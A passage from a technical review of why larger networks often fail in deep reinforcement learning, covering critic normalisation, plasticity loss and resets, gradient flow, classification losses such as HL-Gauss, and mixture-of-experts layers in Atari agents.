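Here norm rescales the mixture to length 1, and β is a list of learned mixing weights. After every training update, the algorithm rescales the weight vectors to length 1. Separate learned multipliers control the scale of the network's outputs. SimbaV2 also rescales rewards and predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single value.

This last change makes it harder to attribute the gains to normalisation alone. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) applied the SimbaV2 design to agents that balance several objectives. The design improved results on seven control tasks, and in the paper's ablations, the distributional critic proved to be a central component.

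### Why did the same block fail in 2021?

SimBa's residual block has the same formula as the one that failed in 2021. One important difference is that SimBa normalises the features after the last block, just before the output. In the 2021 design, layer normalisation limits what enters each block, but nothing limits how much W₂ adds to the skip connection, so the features that reach the output can keep growing. BRO normalises each block's contribution before adding it to the skip connection. Spectral normalisation has a related effect, since it limits how much W₁ and W₂ can enlarge the normalised input.

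The two-state example shows why the size of the features matters. If the network rescales the features of both states to length 1, the features 1 and 2 both become 1. The multiplier falls from 1.098 to

1 + 0.1(0.99 − 1) = 0.999

The value now shrinks slowly towards zero. More generally, if all states have features of the same length, φ(s)·φ(s') cannot exceed φ(s)·φ(s), so the condition for a runaway target cannot hold when γ is below 1. This argument covers only the output layer. A deep network also changes its features as it learns, so normalisation does not guarantee stability.

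The agents differed in other ways. The Bjorck team's agent learned from images and used four critic blocks and two actor blocks. SimBa learned from physical measurements, used two critic blocks and one actor block by default, and grew mainly in width. BRO added weight decay and resets. Input scale is a less likely explanation, because the 2021 image encoder already ended with layer normalisation.

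Lee and colleagues removed one of these differences by giving the plain, spectral, BRO and SimBa critics the same input normalisation. The plain critic still did not improve with width, while the other three did, SimBa most of all. This suggests that the arrangement of the normalisation matters. A more direct test would add only SimBa's final normalisation to the 2021 agent.

### Why does the critic gain more than the actor?

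Most successful scaling has enlarged the critic. Lee and colleagues found that making SimBa's critic wider or deeper generally improved performance, with width the better choice, while enlarging the actor tended to reduce it. Their default critic is 512 units wide and their actor 128. Nauman and colleagues also found that a larger actor brought little benefit and some harm. Both results agree with earlier PPO experiments on simulated robots, where wider value networks had no apparent downside but wider policies sometimes did.

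One possible reason is that the critic must learn a harder function than the actor. It must estimate the long-term return of many actions in each state, including poor ones, whereas the actor only needs to produce good actions. Many different value functions also lead to the same best action. A larger actor cannot correct a critic that ranks actions wrongly, because the actor learns from the critic's estimates.

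The actor's design can still affect how well it scales. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that layer normalisation consistently helped actors. Removing a fixed set of connections before training let them scale further, apparently in part because it preserved their ability to keep learning. The critic stayed at 3 million parameters and the encoder at 37 million, so the improvement came from changes to the actor. Enlarging the critic is still the better-supported choice for control tasks, but the poor results for larger actors do not establish a general limit on actor size.

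### When do large critics still diverge?

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, studied large critics without normalisation. In their SAC agents, the actor and the critic each had two hidden layers of 2,048 units. They stopped a run if the critic's loss exceeded 100 million or its average value estimate exceeded one million in magnitude.

On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, all ten runs with large networks and 16 updates per step failed within 30,000 steps. None of the 24 runs with standard networks of 256 units failed within 40,000 steps. The large agents also used batches of 2,048 records instead of 256, so the comparison does not isolate network size. On HalfCheetah, however, the same large networks never triggered the stopping rule, even with 16 updates per step.

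With four updates per step, identical Walker2d agents had very different outcomes depending on the random seed, and 31 of 64 runs failed within 80,000 steps. The growth of their value estimates by step 15,000 already gave a fair indication of which would fail soonest, even though the estimates in runs that later failed were typically still less than a hundredth of the level at which they would fail. Values also grow in the two-state example, but there they multiply by a constant factor, while the values of real critics grew quickly at first and then more slowly.

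Layer normalisation prevented these failures, but it also reduced returns in short training runs that were stable without it. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of agents from the same seeds, with and without layer normalisation in the critic. Seventeen of the plain agents failed, and none of the normalised ones did. In the 15 pairs where neither agent failed, however, the median return was 85 with normalisation and 252 without it. These runs lasted only 80,000 steps, compared with one million in the BRO experiments, so the normalised critics may have just learned more slowly at the start.

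Normalisation can also make the critic more sensitive to small differences between actions. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots with a fixed, pretrained policy and a small network that learns corrections to it. The corrections are often scaled down to about a tenth of their original size, which makes their effects hard for the critic to detect. Layer and hyperspherical normalisation improved learning by about the same amount on three manipulation tasks, and both made the critic more sensitive to the corrections. Bjorck's team, by contrast, had aimed to limit the critic's slope with respect to actions. The 2026 results suggest that a useful critic must also remain sensitive enough to tell similar actions apart, which may help explain why the spectral critic did so badly on the dog tasks.

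Another approach keeps the critic large but restricts how it can change. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, froze the random starting weights W₀ in the critic's main blocks and trained only a correction:

W = W₀ + BA

A and B are narrow matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 outputs, full training adjusts about 1 million weights. Training a rank-8 correction adjusts only 20,480, although the layer still uses the full matrix to compute its output.

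In a small test problem, the researchers compared this method with full training. When they supplied the correct values as fixed targets, the greater freedom of full training helped, and it had the lowest error. When the critic had to bootstrap from off-policy data, the targets depended on its own estimates, and that freedom was harmful. The small corrections then did better, and a correction of rank 1 did best.

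Zhuang and colleagues then applied the method to SimbaV2 and a successor of BRO's critic on seven difficult control tasks, and to a third agent on six robotics tasks. It gave the best or competitive results on most of these tasks. The restricted critics also had lower training losses. This fits better with the 2021 explanation that large critics can become difficult to train when their targets change as they do than with Zhuang and colleagues' description of the benefit as reduced overfitting, because a restriction that only prevented memorisation would normally raise the training loss.

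## Do large agents lose the ability to keep learning?

An agent can fail without the visible sign of exploding value estimates, because its network has become slow to fit anything new. Researchers call a network's ability to keep learning its plasticity, and many suspect that large agents perform worse than expected because they lose it.

### How the training problem drifts

An agent's network meets a slightly different problem after every batch of experience, and it starts on each one with the weights that suited the last, not with fresh random ones. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, wrote down how the problem changes. Let μₖ be the mix of states and actions in a replay buffer that holds k episodes, and let d be the mix in the next episode. Adding that episode gives

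μₖ₊₁ = k/(k + 1) · μₖ + 1/(k + 1) · d

Each new episode makes up a smaller share of the training data, from 1% for the 100th episode to 0.1% for the 1,000th. An agent that has just found a better way to act therefore trains mostly on records of worse behavior. Its bootstrapped targets also change as its value estimates do.

If the network fitted the previous problem as well as it could, its first gradient on the new problem has two parts. One is the gradient from the new episode, multiplied by 1/k, and the other comes from the change in the targets. Wu and colleagues drop the second part to conclude that the learning signal fades in proportion to 1/k. But that part is zero only at the last step of an episode, where the target includes no later value. The formula also assumes that the buffer never discards anything. In a buffer of limited size, like DQN's, the share of new data stops falling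 once the buffer is full.

A network can also become hard to retrain because some of its ReLU units stop learning. If the targets drop sharply, a large update may push the weighted sum of a unit's inputs below zero for every state in the buffer. The unit's output and slope are then zero for all of those states, so later updates cannot change its incoming weights. The unit still counts toward the network's size but contributes nothing to its output unless its inputs shift enough to make the sum positive again.

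### Two measures of a worn-out network

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a way to count such units. Run a batch of states through the network and record each unit's average absolute output, a. Then divide it by the average for the whole layer:

sᵢ = aᵢ / mean(a)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold. In a layer of four units with average outputs of 6, 3, 2.99 and 0.01, the mean is 3, and dividing each output by the mean gives scores of 2, 1, 0.997 and 0.003. With a threshold of 0.01, only the last unit is dormant, so the dormant share is 25%. Because the score is relative to the layer's mean, units don't become dormant if the whole layer weakens in proportion.

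Sokar's team found that the share of dormant units in DQN's network rose during training on Atari, and rose faster with more updates per step. The share also rose when the agent trained on a fixed set of data, but not when the researchers gave it fixed targets, so moving targets were a likelier cause than changing data. Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, which leaves the network's output almost unchanged. ReDo reduced the share of dormant units and helped preserve the agent's scores when it made many updates per step.

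The second measure, effective rank, detects units that are active but redundant. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues introduced it to reinforcement learning in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Take the features from the last hidden layer for many states and stack them as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each independent direction in which the features vary. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

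(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

where d is the number of features and δ is usually 0.01. If the singular values are 60, 25, 10, 4.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first four account for 99.5% of the total and the first three for only 95%, so the effective rank is 4. If they are 97, 2.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 2, and the layer's six features do the work of about two.

Kumar's team found that the effective rank fell as agents trained on bootstrapped targets, often alongside their performance. Adding a penalty that kept the rank up improved results in several settings. A later, broader study, *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2022), found that the link between rank and performance held in restricted settings but disappeared when the researchers varied the training settings more widely. A low rank may therefore indicate a problem in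 some agents but not in others.

### The primacy bias

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration that early training can do lasting damage to an agent. The researchers let a SAC agent collect 100 steps of experience on a simulated four-legged robot, then made 100,000 updates on those steps alone. The agent never recovered, even though they trained it in the usual way afterward.

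In another test, an agent learned badly because it made many updates per step. A new agent trained on the data it had collected learned well, so the data was good enough and the fault lay in the old agent's network.

As a crude remedy, the researchers gave SAC's networks new random weights every 200,000 steps but kept the replay buffer. The agent's return dropped after each reset, then climbed quickly, often above its previous level. In agents that learn from Atari screens, the researchers reset only the final layer. Resets helped most at high replay ratios, where an agent has the most opportunity to overfit its early data.

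A successful reset does not show what was wrong with the old weights. They may have lost plasticity, or the critic's values may have become so inflated that only a fresh start could correct them. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing and colleagues, 2024) attributed the primacy bias to early value divergence instead of overfitting. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tracked both possibilities. To measure plasticity directly, they gave a copy of the network a new task at intervals during training. The targets were the network's own current outputs plus the sine of a random angle, and the score was the share of the error that a fixed number of updates removed:

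P = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

The expected squared sine is 0.5, so the starting error is always about the same. If training reduces it to 0.1, P is 0.8. Unlike dormancy and rank, which describe the inside of a network, P measures whether the network can learn.

One study trained SAC on three simulated robots and added random noise to either the sensors or the motors. Resets improved returns on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the amount of sensor noise. On the easiest task, neither resets nor layer normalisation helped. Plasticity fell most early in training, as the primacy bias would predict, but in the hardest noisy settings agents failed mainly because of unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. Resets alone gave higher returns than resets with layer normalisation at every level of sensor noise, but lower returns under motor noise. Each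 setting had only five runs, so these differences between remedies are less certain than the overall benefit of resets.

### Continual learning and the slippery ant

If plasticity loss is a general property of neural networks, it should also appear without bootstrapping. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained an image classifier on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the accuracy of a linear model. Later tasks were no harder on average, so the network had become worse at learning. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, largely prevented the decline by repeatedly reinitialising a small fraction of little-used units.

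Another experiment tested PPO on a simulated four-legged ant whose friction with the ground changed every two million steps, to a value between 0.02 and 2.00. Ordinary PPO's performance collapsed. Changing the Adam optimiser's settings delayed the collapse, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, prevented it. Adding continual backpropagation gave the best results.

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with 100 random seeds and found another explanation. For each joint, PPO's network outputs an average action, and the agent adds random variation with a standard deviation σ that it learns separately. As σ shrinks, the agent tries fewer alternatives. The gradients also grow at least in proportion to 1/σ and the curvature of the loss in proportion to 1/σ², so an update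 of the usual size can be too large. In ordinary PPO, σ collapsed together with the return. L2 regularisation kept σ higher.

The researchers then recorded how σ changed in the L2 agent and forced the same changes on an ordinary PPO agent with no penalty on its weights. Its returns matched those of the L2 agent. The two also did equally well when they took their average action with no random variation, while the agent with continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower. In a separate test, lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² avoided the collapse, but returns were only slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods.

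This is stronger evidence than another correlation, because the researchers changed σ and left the weights unregularised. It indicates that ordinary PPO's weights remained trainable as long as the agent kept exploring. Grieco and colleagues write that σ fully explains why such remedies work, but matching one remedy in one environment doesn't show that. They did find a similar effect on a simulated robot arm. They locked one of its joints and reset an agent's σ to its starting value, leaving the weights that choose the average action unchanged. That agent solved the new task within 100 training iterations and outperformed agents that kept a small σ.

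### BBF: a larger network with regular resets

BBF, from *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), is the best-known agent that combines a large network with a remedy for the primacy bias. The paper tested it on Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. BBF extends SR-SPR, an earlier agent that already used resets and a high replay ratio and learned to predict its own future features.

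BBF uses the IMPALA image network from the Procgen experiments and makes every layer four times as wide. It makes eight updates per action, 32 times DQN's usual rate, and applies weight decay. Every 40,000 updates, it reinitialises its final layers and moves the weights of its image encoder halfway towards new random values:

W ← 0.5W + 0.5W_random

The encoder thus keeps part of what it has learned. Just after a reset, the network has to relearn values quickly, so BBF makes the task easier at first by training on ten-step returns with a discount factor γ of 0.97. Over the next 10,000 updates, the returns shorten to three steps and γ rises to 0.997. This extends the typical span over which rewards count, 1/(1 − γ), from about 33 steps to about 333. Early targets therefore depend less on unreliable estimates, and later ones take more of the future into account.

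BBF reached an interquartile mean of 1.045, compared with about 0.63 for the earlier SR-SPR, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of all scores, so a few exceptional games cannot dominate it. Unlike the strongest earlier agent on the benchmark, BBF did not plan ahead with a learned model.

In the ablations, a larger network helped only with the right training method. SR-SPR's score collapsed as its network was widened, while BBF's rose up to about four times the standard width. Using a smaller network lowered BBF's score, but so did removing several of the other changes. SR-SPR already had resets, so resets alone did not make a large network useful. BBF's stronger resets and weight decay may have preserved plasticity, limited overfitting to two hours of play, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these effects.

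### Does size make the problem worse?

Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that moving targets do the most damage in networks where gradients already flow poorly. The gradient for an early layer is a product of the slopes of all the layers above it, so if each layer passes on 70% of the signal, less than 3% remains after ten layers.

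Their main agent was PQN, a value-based agent that collects fresh data from 128 copies of a game and uses neither a replay buffer nor a target network. They left its image encoder unchanged and varied the fully connected layers that follow it, using three depths and three widths. The table gives each network's parameter count in millions.

| Depth | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 2.39 | 11.90 | 27.70 |
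| Medium | 3.45 | 21.35 | 53.93 |
| Deep | 4.50 | 30.79 | 80.15 |

On the two Atari games in the first test, only the shallow networks scored well. A deep, narrow network has about a sixth of the parameters of a shallow, wide one, so parameter count poorly predicts which networks failed. Extra depth also didn't help SAC on Ant, although extra width did. In the deeper networks, the gradients shrank almost to zero, more units were dormant, and the effective rank fell. DQN and Rainbow also got worse as their networks grew.

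To check whether deep networks failed only when the problem changed during training, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained networks with the same fully connected layers to classify images. With fixed labels, networks of all sizes learned well. When the researchers shuffled the labels at intervals, shallow networks partly recovered after each shuffle, but deep ones collapsed and their gradients faded.

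Two remedies each restored both the gradients and the scores of deep networks. The first sends the image encoder's output directly to every later layer, which gives gradients a short path back to the encoder. The second replaces PQN's usual optimiser, a variant of Adam, with Kron, which accounts for how weights interact when computing an update. Kron works without changing the network, so the benefit does not depend on the extra connections.

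Another test varied how many of the five blocks in a large network received the encoder's output. The average score on ten Atari games rose with each added connection, from 0.25 with one to 0.58 with all five. In tests on all 57 games, PQN with both remedies beat the original PQN in 90% of games, with a median improvement of 83%. PPO improved in 84% of games, by a median of 31%, although it also gained layer normalisation, which PQN already had.

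Most other remedies failed. Weight decay, weight clipping, different activation functions and gradually changing learning rates each left the ten-game average between −0.27 and −0.22, slightly worse than random play. Only a learning rate 12 times higher partly worked, raising the average to 0.16. That fits the idea that the weights were changing too little. But Adam-type optimisers largely rescale small gradients before applying them, so small gradients alone should not stop learning. The gradients may have been so small or noisy that their direction carried little information.

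This is good evidence that something about gradient flow causes deep agents to fail, since two quite different interventions repaired it and scores rose with the number of connections. The evidence on plasticity is weaker. Dormant units and low rank are only correlated with failure, and a deep agent that scores badly from the start may never have had any plasticity to lose. Applying a probe like Bordne and Biedenkapp's at several points in training would help to show whether an agent lost its plasticity or never had it.

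Creus Castanyer and colleagues also enlarged SimBa beyond the 17 million parameters of the earlier tests. Their largest critic had eight blocks of 2,048 units, or roughly 270 million weights judging by the layer sizes. SimBa got worse as it grew with its usual optimiser, but improved with Kron. Their settings also include larger actors, which Lee and colleagues had found harmful, so the larger critic may not be the only cause of the decline. Kron also slows training. The largest PQN network took 7 hours 42 minutes to train with Kron and 1 hour 27 minutes without it.

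### Fading gradients or unhelpful data?

Wu and colleagues tried to strengthen the gradients by changing the data and leaving the network alone. Their method draws recent records from the replay buffer more often, with a weight of

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

A record's weight falls steadily for up to T steps, but never below a fixed minimum. This weighting raised scores by 13.7% to 30.1%. For SAC with SimBa's network on a simulated running humanoid, the gain was largest with five updates per step. Reversing the weighting to favour old records shrank gradients and lowered returns below those from uniform sampling.

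The reversed test shows that the age of the data matters, but the gradient may not be the reason, because recent records are also more relevant to the current policy. Wu and colleagues prove that an agent's shortfall depends on its value errors along the paths of its current policy and the best policy, not on its errors in old data. Weighting recent data could therefore help even a network with perfect plasticity. Old data also cannot explain why deep PQN agents fail, because PQN has no replay buffer.

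Training on a fixed dataset removes the drift in data and leaves only the drift in targets. In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) used this setting to study a different kind of critic. An ordinary critic computes a value in one pass. A flow-matching critic starts from a random number z and moves it towards the value in K small steps:

z ← z + v(z, t, s, a) / K

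The critic network outputs a velocity for a given state, action and time, and training corrects that velocity at points all along the path. When the target changes, the critic can adjust how it combines its existing features over the steps along the path, which reduces the need to overwrite them.

After 500,000 updates on four robot navigation and manipulation tasks, the researchers froze all but the last two layers and continued training. Ordinary critics, including versions with skip connections or a transformer, fell to almost no success on nearly every task. The flow-matching critics recovered to about the level of their unfrozen counterparts on all but one task. A version trained to predict the final value at every step instead of a velocity performed about as badly as an ordinary critic. In another test, with many updates per step and new experience added to the dataset, the flow-matching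 critic reached roughly twice the final return of an ordinary one.

The freezing test shows that the frozen layers' features stayed useful as the targets moved. It does not show whether the network could still learn new features, since frozen layers cannot learn. Agrawalla and colleagues make a stronger case that moving targets matter, because the two critics' features differed under bootstrapping but looked similar when both trained on measured returns. But they compared ways of computing a value at a given scale, so their results do not show whether moving targets harm larger critics more.

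Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested the effect of size directly in language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of text per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and discarded the copy.

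Learning other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, but in every model the trend eventually reversed. It did so after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. The researchers fitted the number of language blocks before the reversal, T, to the number of parameters, P:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.827

Doubling the model's size makes the reversal happen about 1.8 times later. A model with a billion parameters would reach it after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion fragments of text, though that model would be much larger than any tested. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of task.

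The share of dormant units was again an unreliable sign of lost plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. In the 12-million-parameter model, the dormant share stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but the model's ability to learn Vietnamese kept declining, and its loss of plasticity was among the most severe.

These models grew deeper as well as wider, from about 4 layers to 16 judging by their parameter counts, and the larger ones kept their plasticity for longer. This suggests that extra parameters do not in themselves make a network lose plasticity sooner. However, the models had normalisation and skip connections throughout, learning rates suited to their size, and targets from real text. A deep agent with plain layers has none of these advantages, and no equivalent measurement exists for critics that train on their own predictions.

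## Did the usual loss function and network layout waste the added parameters?

Agents that learn values from images mostly followed DQN in fitting each value by squared error and passing the whole output of their image layers into one very large layer. Both choices worked well enough in small networks, but later experiments suggest that they limited performance once researchers made the networks larger.

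### Predicting a number or choosing a bin

With squared error, the network outputs a single number ŷ, and training moves it towards the target y by reducing (ŷ − y)². The slope of this loss is 2(ŷ − y), so the training signal grows with the error. If the estimate is 4 and the target is 4.95, the slope is −1.9. With a faulty target of 40, the slope is −72, so that one example outweighs more than 30 ordinary ones.

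A classifier divides the range of possible values into bins. The network gives each bin a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p̂ᵢ that add up to 1. The predicted value is the average of the bin centres zᵢ, weighted by these probabilities:

Q = p̂₁z₁ + p̂₂z₂ + … + p̂ₘzₘ

Training uses the cross-entropy loss to compare the predicted probabilities p̂ᵢ with target probabilities pᵢ. The slope of this loss with respect to the score of bin i is p̂ᵢ − pᵢ, which lies between −1 and 1 however wrong the estimate is. The predicted value cannot leave the range of the bins, so it cannot explode as the values of some large critics did, but the designer has to choose that range in advance.

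The target is still a single number, and there are several ways to turn it into probabilities. The target in the DQN example was 4.95. If the bins have width 1 and are centred on whole numbers, putting all the probability in bin 5 rounds the target to 5. This error of 0.05 is small, but such errors can build up as bootstrapping passes values from state to state. A two-hot target avoids the error by putting 5% in bin 4 and 95% in bin 5, which averages to exactly 4.95.

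HL-Gauss, a method that Imani and White proposed for ordinary regression in 2018, centres a bell curve on the target. Each bin gets the area under its part of the curve:

pᵢ = Φ((zᵢ + w/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((zᵢ − w/2 − y)/σ)

Here w is the width of a bin, σ is the standard deviation of the curve, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ at 0.75 of a bin width, the target of 4.95 becomes:

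| Bin | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.6% | 24.8% | 49.4% | 21.2% | 1.9% |

Bins 2 and 8 together hold the remaining 0.1%, and the average is again 4.95. Spreading probability across neighbouring bins helps when the target moves. In the DQN example, later updates raised the target from 4.95 to 5.94. The old and new HL-Gauss targets share about half of their probability, compared with 6% for the two-hot targets.

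### Did classification help larger networks?

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested HL-Gauss in a range of existing agents, starting with a standard DQN on 60 Atari games, with 200 million frames and five runs per game. HL-Gauss beat squared error in about three-quarters of the games, and by at least 10% in half of them.

HL-Gauss also beat C51, an older agent that uses classification to predict the whole distribution of returns. HL-Gauss predicts only the average return, so C51's success may come more from the classification loss than from modelling the distribution. However, two-hot targets did worse than squared error, so the choice of target probabilities matters too.

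The researchers then tried larger networks. "Replaced loss" is the one that HL-Gauss was up against.

| Task | Largest network (parameters) | Replaced loss | Gain from HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many Atari games or game variants per agent | 44 and 80 million | squared error | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| Wordle | 125 million | squared error | 40% |
| Simulated robot grasping | 60 million | squared error | 67% higher peak |
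| Chess without search | 270 million | classification into a single bin | 70%, based on the gap to the Stockfish engine |

The Wordle and robot experiments each used one network size, so they show that HL-Gauss is a better loss at that size but don't test scaling. The chess experiments used networks of three sizes, but trained them on values that Stockfish had already computed, with no bootstrapping.

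The best evidence on size comes from agents that learned 63 variants of the game Asteroids at once. Farebrother's team trained networks of up to 44 million parameters for 15 billion frames, with five runs each. Beyond a mid-sized network, agents trained with squared error got much worse as they grew, while those trained with HL-Gauss improved slightly. In another experiment, with only one run per setting, a single network learned 40 Atari games from recorded play. Scores with squared error stopped improving partway up the range of sizes, while scores with HL-Gauss kept rising up to 80 million parameters, where they were about 45% above the best earlier result.

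### Why does classification help?

Farebrother and colleagues gave a network the same bins and softmax but trained the average Q with squared error. It did no better than an ordinary network, so limiting the range of values does not explain the gain. With squared error, the gradient for bin i's logit is 2(Q − y) · p̂ᵢ(zᵢ − Q). If the network has put nearly all its probability on one wrong bin, this is close to zero for every bin, so training barely corrects the mistake. Cross-entropy gives a large gradient in the same case.

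Other tests pointed to noise and moving targets. When the researchers added random amounts to the rewards in recorded Atari games, HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error. Their usual Atari setup is also noisy, because the game repeats the previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. Without these repeats, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well across 60 games, so the advantage of HL-Gauss in standard DQN depended on randomness in the game.

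In one test of moving targets, networks learned to predict numbers from images while all the numbers were repeatedly raised by a constant. The network with squared error became slower to fit each new set, while the classifiers kept their speed. In another test, agents learned from recorded games with SARSA, which builds its target from the next action in the record instead of the action that currently looks best. SARSA still bootstraps, but the policy it evaluates never changes. With this fixed policy, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. Both results fit the evidence from flow-matching critics that moving targets cause much of the difficulty, although neither test varied network size.

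Another approach leaves squared error in place and changes what the network predicts. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an action's advantage changes less than its value as the policy improves. They split the return into

return = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ + Bₜ)

V(s₀) is the value of the starting state, Aₜ is the advantage of the action at step t, and Bₜ is the gain or loss from chance in how the environment then responds. Suppose a state is worth 10, the agent picks an action worth 12, and the game happens to move to a position worth 15. Ignoring discounting, A is 2 and B is 3. If the agent can estimate both terms, it can subtract them from rewards that an older policy collected. It can then learn from many real rewards in a row without correcting for the older policy's different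 choices. The paper's agent used 16 steps at a time.

Estimating luck requires a model of what else could have happened. The agent therefore learns to predict a small set of possible next states, represented as compact features instead of full images. Pan and Schölkopf report that, on 47 Atari games with five runs each, performance improved with the network's capacity and roughly matched Rainbow's using a tenth of the data. Their agent also had a memory and a 15-layer image network, so the comparison with Rainbow does not isolate the effect of the new objective.

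### Where DQN keeps its weights

A better loss does not solve the whole problem. Rainbow already uses C51's classification loss, and it still got worse when researchers widened its network. The network's layout is another possible explanation.

DQN's image encoder consists of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters across the image and records where each filter's pattern appears. The last one has 64 filters and produces a 7 × 7 grid for each, or 3,136 numbers in all. DQN flattens these into a single list and feeds them to a dense layer of 512 units, in which every unit has a separate weight for every number. The 2015 network's weights are distributed as follows:

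| Part of the network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Three convolutional layers | about 78,000 |
| Dense layer, 3,136 × 512 | about 1,606,000 |
| Output layer for 18 actions | about 9,000 |

About 95% of the weights are in the one layer between the encoder and the rest of the network, and doubling that layer's width adds another 1.6 million weights there. The layer also lacks the efficiency of convolution, because a filter uses the same weights everywhere on the screen, while a dense unit has to learn separately what a pattern means in each of the 49 grid positions.

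If the network first averaged each filter's grid into one number, the dense layer would receive 64 inputs and need only about 33,000 weights (64 × 512). Researchers tried several more complicated changes before arriving at this one.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts replaces one layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a learned rule that decides what each expert receives. In many large language models, the experts process tokens, which are fragments of text. An image encoder has no obvious tokens, so Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, made one from each position in the encoder's output grid. In DQN's encoder, this would give 49 tokens of 64 numbers each.

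Their best version, Soft MoE, feeds the experts weighted averages of all the tokens:

x̃ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₉x₄₉

The network learns the weights w, which add up to 1. Each expert processes one or more of the weighted averages, and the module then combines the results.

The researchers trained DQN and Rainbow on 20 Atari games for 200 million steps, with five runs per game. Going from one expert to eight with Soft MoE raised Rainbow's score by 20%, while widening the ordinary dense layer by the same factor lowered it by about 40%. A more common type of MoE, which sends each token to one expert, also helped Rainbow, but adding more experts did not raise the score further. In agents designed to learn from little data, Soft MoE made no real difference after 100,000 interactions but helped after 50 million steps.

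Farebrother's team combined Soft MoE with the HL-Gauss loss in DQN. Scores were about 30% higher than with squared error regardless of the number of experts, so the new loss helped at every size but did not change how the agent scaled.

Some of the results suggested that the extra parameters were not the main cause. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that Rainbow did just as well when they narrowed the experts until the whole module was no larger than one full-sized expert. They attributed the gains largely to how the module divides the network, but Rainbow also improved with a single expert, which involves no such division.

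### Tokens instead of a flat list

In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) tested which component of the SoftMoE module mattered. They gave the experts more capacity so that they no longer had to specialise, added the module's extra layer to the ordinary network, and replaced the weighted averages with individual tokens. None of these changes accounted for the gains. A single wide expert did about as well as several of normal width.

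The improvement came from tokenisation. In a simplified Rainbow without experts, the researchers applied the dense layer to each token separately, then added or averaged the results. This change alone improved the scores significantly. Performance fell when they scrambled the encoder's output before dividing it into tokens, so it matters that each token holds the features of one place on the screen.

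Another of their tests came close to simple averaging. A single expert with only one slot received just one weighted average of all the grid positions, yet it performed about as well as with the full number of slots. The agent evidently did not need separate weights for every position.

"Parameter scaling" is a loose description of these results, because the agents benefited from more units in a layer that had far fewer weights than a flattened one of equal width. With DQN's layer sizes, an expert with 512 units has about 33,000 weights to process a token and another 33,000 to convert its output back into one. Eight experts would have about 524,000 weights, a third of the number in the flattened layer they replace. Most of the tests used a different encoder, so the exact figures differ, but the principle is the same.

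The benefit also depended on the algorithm. Sokar and colleagues note that Soft MoE had not given similar gains in PPO and SAC, which have separate actors.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

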